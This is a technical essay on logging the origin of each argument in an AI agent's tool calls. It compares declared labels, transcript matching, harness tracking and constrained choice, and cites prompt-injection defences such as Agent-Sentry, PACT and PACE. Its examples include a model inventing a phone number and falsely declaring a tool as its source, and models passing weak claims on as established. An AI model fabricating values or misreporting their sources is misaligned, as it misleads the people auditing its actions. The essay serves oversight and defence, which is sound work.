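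The people who recorded the booking dialogues often failed to distinguish values the user supplied from values the user only approved. Zang and colleagues report that some workers recorded every value the user agreed with, while others recorded only what the user had specified. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) describes two nearly identical conversations in which a user asks for architecture in the city centre, the system suggests All Saints Church, and the user asks for details. Only one of the two records includes the church's name. Either choice is defensible if a record has only one field for the value, but separate fields for origin and approval would show that the system supplied the name and the user accepted it.

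TripPy's `dontcare` is also a form of approval. A user who says "any service is fine" has let the model choose but hasn't supplied a value. If the model then picks "express", that value would still be labeled `inferred`, with a note that the user left the choice open. Three approval labels would cover most cases: none, confirmed and left open.

Approving each value doesn't amount to approving the whole action. In another example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets. The agent might have copied the amount and the payee correctly from tool returns, and every label would then look reassuring. But the decision to pay was unsupported, and it has no label because it isn't an argument.

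### Rules for hard cases

If the user writes "Send it the usual way" and the model chooses standard post, the user has referred to a value without stating it. The label depends on where the model found the value. If it came from a saved preference, the label is `memory`. If it came from a list of past orders, the label is `tool_return` when all of them went by standard post and `inferred` when some went by express. If the model had neither source, the label is `invented`, even if standard post is a sensible choice.

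A value that matches something the user wrote should be labeled `stated` only if the user gave it for that argument. Suppose the user mentions that the lamp is from order 250, and the model sets the insured value to 250. The right label is `invented`, because an order number is no reason to insure the lamp for that amount. Ma and colleagues' rules would classify the value as visible, because they ignore which argument the text was about. If the user had said that the lamp cost 250, the label would be `inferred`, because the model would have had a reason to choose that amount.

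If the model omits `insured_value`, the courier's server may fill in 0, which leaves the parcel uninsured even though the call contains no value to label. If the schema declares that default, the record should list the argument as `default` and note that the server supplied it. If the schema declares no default, the record should list the argument as "omitted" until a tool return shows what the server used, because recording 0 would be a guess.

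A value the user asked for is labelled `stated` even if the model would have chosen it anyway. This applies if the user asks for express delivery and the model would have picked it regardless, or if the user declines insurance and the schema's default is also 0. The label means that the user's words support the value, but it doesn't prove that they caused it. Finding out what the model would have done without the instruction would mean running the request again without it, probably several times.

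When the model corrects a value the user stated, the label should be `inferred`, and the record should keep the user's original words. For example, the user might write "Friday, December 12", but December 12 is a Saturday in 2026. The model has to decide whether the day or the date is wrong, and if it writes 2026-12-11, that value is inferred. The same applies to corrected spellings. *EVA-Bench* allows an agent to try variants of a name, such as swapping "b" and "d", after a lookup fails. This is a sensible way to find a customer, but it can also find the wrong one.

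When a tool return offers several candidates and the request doesn't settle which is right, the label should be `inferred`, with the tool return as its source. If the contacts lookup had returned two people called Dana, for example, the address A-4471 would still have come from the tool return, but the model would have chosen it over the other address. Labeling it `tool_return` would hide that choice, which is what a reviewer most needs to see.

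When a value passes through several calls, its label should record where it first entered the conversation, as Zang and colleagues did when a taxi's destination came from the restaurant slot. For example, the courier's confirmation might repeat the number 555-0134, which the model invented, and the model might then copy it from there into a text message to Dana. Labelling the copy `tool_return` would make the invented number look well supported. The same risk is a reason to store the original label with anything the agent saves to memory.

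### The cost of finer labels

Each extra label gives people another way to disagree. Merging some of the seven labels can only raise the rate of agreement or leave it unchanged, because two people who chose the same label will still agree after the merge. It is harder to say how much using all seven would lower agreement, because none of these studies had the same people label the same arguments with both a coarse and a fine set.

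The available figures on agreement between annotators come from simpler tasks. Two members of She's team checked 188 agent runs for misaligned actions and marked the first one in each run that had any. They disagreed on eight runs, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Ma and colleagues' study, two people checked whether arguments already marked wrong were in fact wrong, and they agreed on 94% of the cases from one benchmark and 88% from another. Neither task involved deciding whether a value was `reformatted` or `inferred`, which would probably lower agreement.

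Qian and colleagues found that workers usually agreed about recording what the user had said, but not about recording values that came from the system. The researchers' corrections changed more than 70% of the dialogues and improved the measured accuracy of slot-tracking models by 7% to 10%. Most of the corrections didn't need fresh human judgement, because the researchers corrected the test dialogues by hand and then wrote scripts to apply the same corrections to the rest. In a check of 200 dialogues, the scripts had made the right decision in 193. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the lack of an agreed rule, and a written guide could have prevented it.

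Before the seven labels are adopted, two people should independently label a sample of real calls and count how often they disagree on each pair of labels. If they often confuse `tool_return` and `memory`, and nobody would act differently on the two, merging them loses little. `inferred` and `invented` should stay separate even if people sometimes confuse them, because an inferred value comes with a reason that someone can check. When the labellers can't agree on whether such a reason exists, `invented` is the safer choice, since the worst result is an unnecessary question to the user.

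## Capturing the origin of each value

Two people can label a sample of calls by hand, but an agent in daily use makes far too many calls for that. Software has to produce the labels, and there are four ways to do it:

- The model declares where it got each value.
- A program matches each value against the conversation after the call.
- The harness tracks values as they move from one call to the next.
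- The harness lets the model choose only among values with known sources.

The origin of a value is hard to capture because a model normally writes out every value afresh, even one it is copying. A declaration relies on the model's own account of how it produced the value. Matching and tracking are attempts to reconstruct this from outside the model. With a fixed list of choices, the model selects a value instead of writing it out.

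### Asking the model to declare its sources

A declared label is an origin label written by the model that made the call. To collect such labels, a developer adds fields to the tool's schema for the model to fill in. *Explainable AI Agents* (Tzolov, 2025) describes a feature of Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications, that does this without changing the tool. The developer lists and describes the extra fields, and Spring AI adds them to the schema before sending it to the model. The model fills them in along with the ordinary arguments. Spring AI then removes the extra fields from the call and passes them to a function that can log them. The tool receives only the arguments it expects, so this also works for tools that someone else runs.

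In Tzolov's example, a user asks what to wear in Amsterdam. The model calls a weather tool with the location "Amsterdam", its reason for the call, its confidence and some notes to remember. These extra fields describe the call as a whole, so a developer who wants origin labels has to define fields for each argument. For the phone number in the lamp example, the model might write:

```
"phone": "555-0134",
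"phone_origin": "tool_return",
"phone_source": "contacts lookup"
```

This declaration is false, because Dana's contacts entry has no phone number, but it looks just like a true one. For `service`, the model might declare `inferred` and add "needs to arrive by Friday". That reason is useful, since searching the transcript can't supply one, but it may not be why the model picked express delivery. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning is more text from the model, not an observation of how it arrived at the call. They consider declared records the weakest kind and give the example of citations, which a model can attach to claims that the cited text doesn't support.

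The list of permitted labels should include one for "no source". Otherwise, a required label may lead the model to name a source it doesn't have, just as a required phone field may lead it to make up a number. Even with this option, the model will mislabel any guess it fails to identify as one, though training might reduce this problem.

Recording a label and a source for each argument would add 12 fields to `ship_parcel`. The harness would have to send a longer schema each time, and the model would have to fill in the extra fields on every call. Tzolov warns that too many extra fields can confuse the model and use more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). It therefore makes sense to ask for declarations only for arguments where a wrong value would matter, such as the address and the phone number.

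### Declarations that code can check

Code can check part of a declaration if the model has to point to a stored record. In *DREAMS*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for density functional theory, a way of calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Agents doing this work choose many numerical settings, and a poor choice can spoil a result without causing an error message.

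DREAMS keeps a registry of tool outputs, each with an eight-character identifier. The registry is append-only, meaning that software can add entries but not change them. A guarded call then goes through five steps:

1. The model states the purpose of the call in a sentence or two and gives a reason for every parameter.
2. Human experts have listed the "sensitive" parameters, which can make a result invalid. For each of these, the model also gives the identifier of the registered result that the value came from.
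3. Code checks that the identifier exists and that the value equals the one in the registry.
4. Judges assess the reasons and the settings.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. The registry stores its output together with the arguments, reasons and sources.

Each entry names the entries it used, so a reader can trace a final number back through all the calls behind it. DREAMS has separate tools for values that aren't complete tool outputs. One does arithmetic on registered numbers. Others extract a value from a longer output and accept it only if it appears there word for word.

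In one test, the agents had to calculate how strongly carbon monoxide binds to two sites on a platinum surface, a task with 26 essential steps. Without the checks, they carried out every step but got only 81% of them right. Some of the errors cancelled out, so their answer was still within 0.2% of a human expert's, and anyone who looked only at that number would have thought the run was sound. With all the checks on, every step succeeded and the error was 0.1%.

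The full checks used about 13 times as many input tokens and 17 to 32 times as many output tokens as the unguarded agents. The judges accounted for about a third of the input and four fifths of the output. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown of one run of each task, the agents without the judges used about nine times as many input tokens as the unguarded agents. Some of these tokens went to further tests and repeated calls, so an agent that only had to name its sources should use fewer.

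During development, agents sometimes obtained valid records for unsupported values. Even a correct reference proves only that the value equals a registered one, not that it suits the new purpose. In the platinum study, the agent reused a spacing of 12 ångströms from earlier calls without testing it. The check before the call accepted the value, but the check on the final report rejected it. A further test found that 12 was adequate and that 10 would also have worked and taken less computation. The record was more reliable as a result, but the agents had to repeat the final calculations.

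For `ship_parcel`, a developer could put `address_id` and `phone` on the list of sensitive arguments. A-4471 would pass because the contacts lookup returned it. If the model cited the same lookup for the phone number, code wouldn't find the number there and would stop the call. DREAMS registers only tool outputs, so "Dana", which came from the user, has no entry to cite. A shopping or courier assistant would need to register the user's messages as well. The developer also has to choose the sensitive arguments, since DREAMS can't identify them.

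### Matching values after the call

A program can also label values without any help from the model, by searching the transcript. A simple version looks like this:

```
for each argument in the call:
    v = normalise(value)
    if v appears in a user turn:                   source = that turn
    else if v appears in an earlier tool return:   source = that return
    else if v equals the schema's default:         source = schema
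    else:                                          source = none found
```

Normalising converts different spellings of a value to one form. The program that Tzanis and Klontzas used to count invented values ignores case, spaces, underscores, hyphens and slashes, so "555-0134" would match "5550134". Dates need their own rule to convert "December 11, 2026" and "2026-12-11" to the same form.

The result for the lamp call is the same as under Ma and colleagues' rules, with only "Dana", A-4471 and the zero getting a source. The invented phone number correctly gets none.

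The delivery date, however, is a missed match, because the program can't convert "Friday" to a date. A weekday rule that uses the message's date would solve this case. But developers can only write rules for expressions they think of, and the next user may write "in time for the weekend". "Express" is even harder to match, because no conversion rule can turn a deadline into a delivery service.

False matches are more serious because they make a value look better supported than it is. If Dana's contacts entry includes the postcode 10027, a plain text search for the insured value, 0, would find a zero inside the postcode and give the contacts lookup as the source. Searching only for whole words and numbers prevents this. For one of their checks, Sequeira and colleagues also ignore values shorter than three characters, but that would exclude quantities such as 12.

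Some false matches get past both of these rules. If the contacts lookup had also returned the courier's helpline number, 555-0134, the model might have entered it as Dana's. The program would find the full number in a tool return and record a source, but the courier would still call the wrong person. If the program saves the text around each match, a reader may notice the mistake. It should also save every match. "Dana" appears in both the user's message and the contacts entry, and if the program saved only the first match, a reader would see only the source it searched first.

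Matching needs no extra fields or text from the model, and it works on old transcripts as long as they are complete. This makes it a sensible starting point, but "none found" should mean only that the search failed.

### Using matching to check declarations

Agent-Sentry, the system by Sequeira and colleagues that records sources and transformations separately, combines declared labels with matching. Extra required fields make the model report both for each argument, and the software removes these fields before the tool runs. Code then tests the reports in several ways:

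- If the model names a source that doesn't exist, the code treats the source as unknown.
- If the model says it copied a value word for word from a trusted source, the code looks for the value there.
- Whatever the model declared, the code searches for the value in tool returns that outsiders could have written, such as emails.

If the model falsely declared that it had copied the phone number from the contacts lookup, the second test would catch it. The tests are less useful for "express", because a value derived from a deadline doesn't have to appear in the user's message.

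Sequeira and colleagues use these records to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to an agent in a web page, email or other document. They trained Agent-Sentry on some of 5,380 recorded runs and tested it on the rest, where it blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs. On tasks from two existing benchmarks that it hadn't been trained on, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Many of those tasks required the agent to take details such as an account number from a file, so legitimate values had the same kind of origin as an attacker's, and even correct labels wouldn't have distinguished them.

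These figures measure blocked attacks. They don't show how often the model declared the right source, because a system can block an attack for the wrong reason. Sequeira and colleagues warn that self-reported sources aren't always reliable and that their tests reduce reliance on these reports but don't eliminate it.

### Tracking values in the harness

The harness handles every message, call and tool return, so it can tag each value when it arrives and carry the tag along. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, do this in PACT, a monitor that checks the tags just before a tool runs. The tag on a value *v* has three parts:

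π(*v*) = ⟨*O*(*v*), τ(*v*), *B*(*v*)⟩

*O* is the set of sources that contributed to the value. τ is its trust level, which is highest for trusted constants, followed by the user's instructions, tool outputs and external content such as web pages. *B* is the set of open obligations, meaning requirements that the value hasn't yet met, such as a check that has to happen before anyone uses it. When two values combine, their tags merge:

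merge(⟨*O*₁, τ₁, *B*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, τ₂, *B*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩

When two values are combined, the result keeps every source and obligation from both and takes the lower of their trust levels. The delivery date in the lamp example combines "Friday", which came from the user, with the current date, which the harness can supply as a trusted value. Its tag would list both sources and have the user's trust level. If the model had also used a timetable from a courier's web page, the trust level would fall to that of external content. Only an approved procedure can discharge an obligation or raise the trust level, and even then the original sources stay in the tag.

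Each tool also has a contract that gives every argument a role and a minimum level of trust. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page may supply the body of the email, whose role is "content", but not the recipient, whose role is "target". A rule that applied to the whole call would have to either block this useful request or allow the recipient to come from the web page.

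An address is also a target, so a contract for `ship_parcel` might require user-level trust for `address_id`. It would then block A-4471, which came from a tool return. To allow it, the developer would have to accept the contacts lookup as a source for this argument or have the user confirm the address. The tag is correct whether or not the value is blocked, so a developer who only needs a record can keep the tags and leave out the blocking.

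Fan and colleagues first tested PACT with correct tags and contracts, which they supplied themselves. In 17 scenarios, it allowed all nine legitimate actions and blocked all eight attacks, which shows that the checking rule works when the origins are correct. In another controlled test, PACT blocked every attack when it kept the sources from earlier calls, but only 80% when it dropped them, because an attacker's value can then pass through a second tool and look harmless afterward.

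The team then had software work out the tags and contracts, and ran PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks. With the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the ordinary tasks. An earlier defence called CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 28.9% to 30.9%. Agents with no defence completed 46.4% to 59.8%. Only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded against the undefended agents, so the results are better evidence of how many ordinary tasks each defence preserves than of how well it stops attacks.

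In a separate test on 20 real tools, PACT identified the origin of a value correctly only 77.4% of the time, because the harness often has to infer what the model did. The checks are fast, with 99% taking less than 272 microseconds.

### Why tracking weakens inside the model

The harness can't observe which passage a value in a model's output came from. In an ordinary program, a line such as `total = price + tax` shows exactly which values produced the new one, but a model's output includes no such record.

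One response is to assume that everything the model read contributed to everything it wrote. This assumption is safe for blocking attacks but poor for labelling origins. The phone number and "express" would both get a tag listing the user's message, the contacts lookup and the schema, so even an invented value would seem to have several sources.

Another response is to match values just before each tool call runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that freezes the call's arguments and compares them with a map of values already in use. If an argument matches, the system connects it to the existing value and its history. Otherwise, it creates a new entry. A-4471 would be connected to the contacts lookup, but the phone number and the converted date would both start new histories, even though the date has a good source.

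PACE also looks for passwords and other protected values that have changed form. It compares a protected value *x* with new text *y* using this rule:

match(*y*, *x*) = 1 if and only if, for some ψ in Ψ, ψ(*x*) occurs in canon_ψ(*y*)

Ψ is a fixed list of ways to encode a value, and canon_ψ puts the new text into a standard form for comparison. PACE can therefore recognise a password in any encoding on the list. It misses paraphrases, translations and values that the model has split into pieces, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In tests on eight benchmarks, PACE let through the smallest share of attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the smallest in another 14. That is a good result for a defence, but many attacks can fail even if PACE traces some values incorrectly.

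*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how the connection to a source gets lost. In one, a research agent rewrites material from a web page so thoroughly that no phrase of the original survives. In another, a search result leads the agent to call a different tool, so it influences the decision but may leave no trace in the text. In a third, an agent saves a financial forecast in its memory and uses it in a report three days later, after any labels kept only in the running program have disappeared.

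The NeuroTaint system analyses the log after the run. It compares the meaning of texts as well as their wording, which helps it detect paraphrases. If it finds no connection, it removes or changes the suspected source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. It also stores labels with anything the agent saves to memory. In the lamp example, such a system might connect "express" with the user's deadline by checking what the model would have chosen without it.

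NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on 400 test scenarios, where 1 would mean that it found every connection and raised no false alarms. FIDES, a system that relies on labels and known paths between tools, scored 0.522. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the problems NeuroTaint addresses, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use. The benchmark also measured only whether untrusted material had reached a sensitive call, which is simpler than labelling every argument. Comparing meanings is of little use for phone numbers and identifiers, where exact matching is better because two similar numbers can belong to different people.

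### Letting the model choose only known values

Tzanis and Klontzas, whose tests produced the earlier figures on invented values, built an alternative agent that generates no text. It uses a decision model, which takes a question and a list of possible answers and assigns a probability to each answer. The first question is which tool to use. A program called the compiler then creates further questions from the tool's schema and the user's request, for about 12 questions per request in all.

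If the schema lists the permitted values, those become the options. For a true-or-false argument, the options are "on", "off" and, if the argument is optional, "not mentioned". For names, numbers and file paths, the compiler has to find candidates itself, and it has four places to get them:

1. the request, including numbers written as words;
2. fixed conversions of what the request says, such as a change of units;
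3. values listed in the schema's descriptions;
4. earlier results and the agent's surroundings, such as the column names of a file.

The options also include "Not specified". The agent sets an optional argument only if the probability reaches 0.7, and it doesn't pass a value that equals the documented default. If a required value is missing, the agent shows the user the argument's name and description and waits for an answer. If the same value is selected for two arguments, the decision model determines which one it belongs to.

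The compiler finds each option in a specific source, so a builder could save that source with the option and use it as the origin label when the option is chosen. TripPy, an older dialogue system, made origins similarly easy to record because it copied each value from the place its mark pointed to.

For `ship_parcel`, "Dana" would be an option from the request and A-4471 an option from the contacts lookup. The agent would leave out the insured value, since it equals the default. The phone number 555-0134 could never be an option, so the agent would ask the user for a number or, if the argument is optional, leave it empty. The compiler couldn't offer the right delivery date without a rule for weekdays. "Express" would be an option from the schema, but the record wouldn't show why the model chose it.

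Tzanis and Klontzas ran this kind of agent with six decision models. None of the 10,888 calls contained an invented value, but the design makes that result almost certain, because the test accepts any value that the compiler offered as an option. The best of the six agents handled 93.9% of 1,952 requests without any mistake, and the weakest handled 81.4%. The best agent based on a language model handled 91.3%. So the ban on writing values didn't have to reduce accuracy, but accuracy depended heavily on the choice of decision model.

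The remaining errors are mostly wrong choices among real values. On the 174 requests that left out a required value, each agent filled the gap with another value from the request in two to six cases. The record would correctly trace such a value to the request, so a reviewer could easily miss the mistake. The agents also made 22 calls in which a value had the wrong form for its argument. Tzanis and Klontzas suggest checking every option against the schema before offering it, which would prevent such calls.

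The compiler sometimes fails to include the right value among the options. The agents did worse than language models on databases full of identifiers. For a set of tools that search clinical trials, the agents got 82.9% of the stated values right on average, while language models with reasoning on got 95.4%. To find out whether the compiler or the decision model caused an error, the researchers replace the decision model with a component that always picks the right answer if it is available. If the call is still wrong, the compiler failed to offer the right value. Anyone who builds such a system will need a test like this, because every new way of writing a value may require another rule.

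The agents took between 1.2 and 10.1 seconds per request. The slowest was also the most accurate. It took more than twice as long as the best language-model setting (4.5 seconds) but used about the same energy per correct request. Another agent took 2.6 seconds and handled 92.9% of requests correctly. The main burden is therefore likely to be writing and maintaining the compiler's rules. The method also can't write emails or other new text, so most assistants could use it for only some of their tool-call arguments.

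### Combining the methods

Most builders will want more than one of these methods. Matching is the easiest to add and can cover every call. For values it can't trace, the model can declare a source and a reason, and code can check whether the source exists and contains the value. The harness can attach tags to tool returns and saved notes, so that an invented number isn't labeled `tool_return` when a later tool repeats it. For addresses, accounts and other identifiers where a mistake would be serious, the model can choose from a list.

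In the lamp example, the harness would offer the model the addresses from the contacts lookup, and the model would pick A-4471. Matching would find the sources of "Dana" and the zero. A small date tool could take "Friday" and the date of the message and return 2026-12-11, so the log would contain the conversion as a separate call. The model would declare its reason for choosing express delivery. The phone number would have neither a match nor a valid declared source, so the assistant would have to ask for it.

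The record should include the method that produced each label. Two values can both be labeled `tool_return` even though one was chosen from a list that the harness built and the only evidence for the other is the model's statement. In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish records that the harness writes as events happen, records that a person or program infers later, and records that the agent declares. They advise against giving a single accuracy figure for a mixture of these.

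| Method | What happens to 555-0134 | Main cost | Typical failure | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared label alone | The model may name a false source | Extra text in every schema and call | The model gives a wrong source or reason | Inferred values, where a reader needs a reason |
| Declared label with a checked reference | Code doesn't find the number in the cited record and stops the call | A registry and extra text; about 13 times the input tokens with every check in DREAMS | The record is real but doesn't suit the purpose | Values that matching can't place and that could do harm |
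| Matching after the call | The program finds no source | A complete transcript and rules for dates and numbers | Chance matches, and missed conversions | Every call, as a baseline and as a check on declarations |
| Tracking in the harness | The number starts a new history, or gets a tag that lists everything the model read | Changes to the harness, plus a contract for each tool if it blocks calls | The connection is lost when the model rewrites a value | Values that pass through several calls or through memory |
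| Choice among known values | The number is never an option, so the agent asks or leaves the field empty | Rules that find and convert the options | The model picks the wrong real value, or the right one isn't on the list | Addresses, accounts and other identifiers |

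## What to write in the log and how to keep it usable

Someone may need to check an origin label months after a call, when the conversation is over and the agent runs on a different model. The harness therefore has to save enough evidence with each label. In the lamp example, the user wrote "Send the blue lamp to Dana so it arrives by Friday." Just before calling `ship_parcel`, the harness could write this record:

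```json
{
  "call_id": "call_7f3",
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:42:08Z",
  "tool": "ship_parcel",
  "schema": {"version": "3.2", "defaults": {"insured_value": 0}},
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": {
      "value": "Dana", "label": "stated",
      "sources": [{"in": "msg_01", "chars": [22, 26], "text": "Dana"}],
      "transformation": "copy", "assigned_by": "matching"
    },
    "address_id": {
      "value": "A-4471", "label": "tool_return",
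      "sources": [{"in": "ret_7f2", "path": "/contacts/0/address_id", "text": "A-4471"}],
      "transformation": "copy", "assigned_by": "matching"
    },
    "deliver_by": {
      "value": "2026-12-11", "label": "reformatted",
      "sources": [{"in": "msg_01", "chars": [44, 50], "text": "Friday"},
                  {"in": "msg_01", "path": "/date", "text": "2026-12-07"}],
      "transformation": "weekday to date", "assigned_by": "date rule"
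    },
    "service": {
      "value": "express", "label": "inferred",
      "sources": [{"in": "msg_01", "chars": [33, 50], "text": "arrives by Friday"},
                  {"in": "schema", "path": "/properties/service/enum"}],
      "transformation": "inference", "assigned_by": "model",
      "reason": "needs to arrive by Friday"
    },
    "insured_value": {
      "value": 0, "label": "default",
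      "sources": [{"in": "schema", "path": "/properties/insured_value/default"}],
      "transformation": "copy", "assigned_by": "matching"
    },
    "phone": {
      "value": "555-0134", "label": "invented",
      "sources": [], "searched": ["instructions", "msg_01", "ret_7f2", "schema"],
      "transformation": null, "assigned_by": "matching"
    }
  },
  "omitted": [],
  "approvals": []
}
```

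The `schema` field gives the version of the tool's schema that the model saw and that version's defaults. If the courier later raises the default insured value from 0 to 50, a reader can still see why the record labels 0 as `default`.

For each argument, `sources` points to the evidence. `msg_01` is the user's message and `ret_7f2` is the result of the contacts lookup. The numbers under `chars` mark where the words start and end in the message, and `path` shows where a value is in structured data. `transformation` describes how the source became the value. `assigned_by` shows that the model itself declared the label on "express", while code assigned the others. The phone number has no source, so `searched` lists where the program looked. A reader who knows of another place, such as notes from an earlier session, can then search there too.

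`omitted` lists any arguments the model left out. `approvals` is empty because the user never saw the values. If the user had clicked "Confirm", the harness would have added an entry listing the arguments shown on the screen, with a reference to the click. One click usually covers several arguments, so a separate list is simpler than an approval field for each one.

### Why the pointer matters more than the label

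If the record gave the phone number only the false label `tool_return`, a reader would have to trust the label or search every tool return. If the record also pointed to `ret_7f2`, the reader could open the contacts entry and see that it has no phone number. With pointers, the company could also relabel old calls if it later changes its set of labels.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes AuthorityFlow, a defence against attacks that plant false arguments. For each argument, it finds the smallest set of facts needed to derive the value, then the evidence for each fact, and keeps the evidence's position in the original source:

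source text → evidence → fact → argument

Recording the facts that connect a value to its source keeps a chance match from being mistaken for a justification. When the model takes an insured value from an order number, as in the earlier example, no fact connects the two, so the order number doesn't justify the value.

The record also needs to include the transformation from evidence to value because, as She and colleagues note, the two don't have to match exactly. For example, a reader couldn't tell from a pointer to "Friday" alone where 2026-12-11 came from.

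Pointers can also connect one call to another. In Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and colleagues use them to count how many untrusted lookups in a row contributed to a value. A value straight from the user has a depth of 0. A value from an untrusted lookup has a depth of 1 plus the greatest depth among that lookup's arguments. For example, if a web search finds a page and the page supplies an account number, the number has a depth of 2. Agent-Sentry treats any source it can't find as hostile. A log kept only for the record should show the broken pointer, but there's no need to treat it as an attack.

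### Values the server fills in

Writing the record before the call ensures that a trace remains if the tool crashes. At that point, however, the harness doesn't know what the server will do. If the model had omitted `insured_value` and the schema declared no default, the harness would add a second entry after the call returned:

```json
{"call_id": "call_7f3", "return_id": "ret_7f3", "status": "ok",
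 "set_by_server": {"insured_value": {"value": 50,
   "source": {"in": "ret_7f3", "path": "/booking/insured_value"}}}}
```

Without this entry, nobody could tell from the log that the lamp was insured for 50. The log should also show both values if the server changes one the model sent, for example by switching from express to standard post because no van was free.

Some tools don't return the final values of their arguments. In Model Context Protocol's schema, structured data is optional in a tool's result, so a server may reply only with "Parcel booked". The harness could look up the booking with another call or leave the argument listed as omitted. It is better if the developer makes the tool return the final value of every argument.

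The log should also include failed calls. The protocol sends a tool's errors back to the model so that the model can correct them, and one of the schema's examples is an error for a missing required argument. If `ship_parcel` had first rejected a call without a phone number and the model had then tried again with 555-0134, the failed call would help explain why the model made up the number.

### What existing standards can hold

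Neither OpenTelemetry nor the Model Context Protocol has a field for recording where an individual argument came from. W3C PROV can express this, but a developer first has to represent each argument as a separate item.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a field for the messages sent to the model. A log that stores these messages with a call's arguments and result may contain every source, but nothing links each argument to its source. *Gen AI* also lists a field for tool schemas, but OpenTelemetry recommends leaving out their optional parts by default because they can be large, so a log may lack the schemas' default values. Logging software may also filter or shorten messages, which can remove the text that a pointer refers to.

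A developer can put origin records in a custom OpenTelemetry field, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret it. OpenTelemetry's standard fields may also change. According to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, the conventions that define them are now in a separate repository and are still marked as in development.

In the Model Context Protocol, a request to call a tool has a `_meta` field alongside the arguments, where developers can add their own data under a name such as `com.example/argument-origins`. A March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends this for organisations that run both the client and the server, and for trying out an idea before proposing it as a standard. Some software doesn't support `_meta`. For example, LangChain's JavaScript adapter had no way to attach it to tool calls when a developer asked for one in *Feature Request*, a post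 on the agent framework's forum.

The blog post also lists five open proposals for new tool annotations, which are short descriptions of how a tool behaves. One is a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Annotations currently describe whole tools rather than individual values, but the group working on them planned to discuss adding them to tool responses. Annotated responses could help a harness label the values a tool returns.

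Sending origin records in `_meta` reduces the user's privacy, because the tool's server would receive quotations from their message. It is usually safer to keep the records in the harness and send only a trace identifier, which both sides can use to connect their logs. Model Context Protocol reserves key names in `_meta` for trace identifiers. According to its specification, the names that clients and servers give for themselves in `_meta` are self-reported and unverified. An origin label sent the same way would be no more reliable.

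Wang and colleagues point out in their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* that PROV has no relation for support or contradiction, so it can't show that a source is poor evidence for a value. An entity with no recorded source might be invented, or it might just be badly logged. The label therefore has to be an extra attribute. Most builders will find JSON easier to write and can convert it to PROV if another organisation needs that format.

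### How labels get lost

During a long run, the harness may drop old messages or replace them with a summary to save space. If the summary contains "Dana: A-4471, 555-0134", the real address identifier and the made-up phone number look equally reliable. A program that looks for the source of each value should search the full log, because a search of only the shortened context would give the summary as the source of both.

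Handing work to another agent can cause a worse error. If the harness passes the summary to the second agent as a user message, matching would label the phone number `stated`, although no user gave it.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell first-hand reports from relayed ones. In one test, a witness told someone what had happened, that person told someone else, and so on for up to six steps. The models had to label the witness's knowledge as direct observation, the first retelling as testimony and every later one as hearsay. Each model received the chains once as shuffled sentences and once as a list of who told whom. The table shows how many of the 60 relayed reports each model mislabelled as testimony.

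| Model | Shuffled sentences | List of who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-30B | 0 | 0 |

The two Qwen models made the opposite mistake and called some first-hand testimony hearsay. The list helped GPT-4.1 and Haiku but made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini much worse, so a model given the links between sources may still misread them.

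In another test, the models answered 100 questions about invented subjects, such as the year a fictional town was founded. Each question came with five web pages that all relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in at most 5%. When one of the pages warned that the claim was unverified, no model did so in more than 4% of cases. The models were much better at following a plain warning than at recognizing on their own that the pages shared a weak source.

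Haiku and Sonnet were among the five cautious models, but their caution depended on how the weak source was worded. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, Haiku accepted 68 of 100 claims that rested on a single source, and Sonnet accepted 53. Summaries can easily remove the wording that signals a weak source, turning "I'm guessing, but maybe 1204" into "1204".

Jiao and colleagues then tested hand-offs directly. Four models read the pages and summarized them, then answered from the summaries alone. The table gives the number of cases out of 100.

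| Model | Recognised the weak source when asked | Called the claim established, using its own summary | Same, with its own label added | Same, with Claude Opus's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o labeled nearly all the sources as weak, but most of its summaries left this out. Adding GPT-4o's label reduced the errors from 76 to 3. With Opus's labels, the four models also accepted all 384 well-supported claims, so they hadn't simply become more cautious.

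A fixed English sentence worked as well as a JSON label. When Opus described the sources in its own words, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 good ones, because the descriptions added unnecessary doubts. So it is better to have code copy a label unchanged than to have a model rephrase it.

The models also followed wrong labels. When a weaker model labelled 41 of the 100 weak claims as well supported, the four models accepted those claims in 159 of 164 answers, and they accepted none of the claims with correct labels. An incorrect origin label would probably spread through later calls in a similar way.

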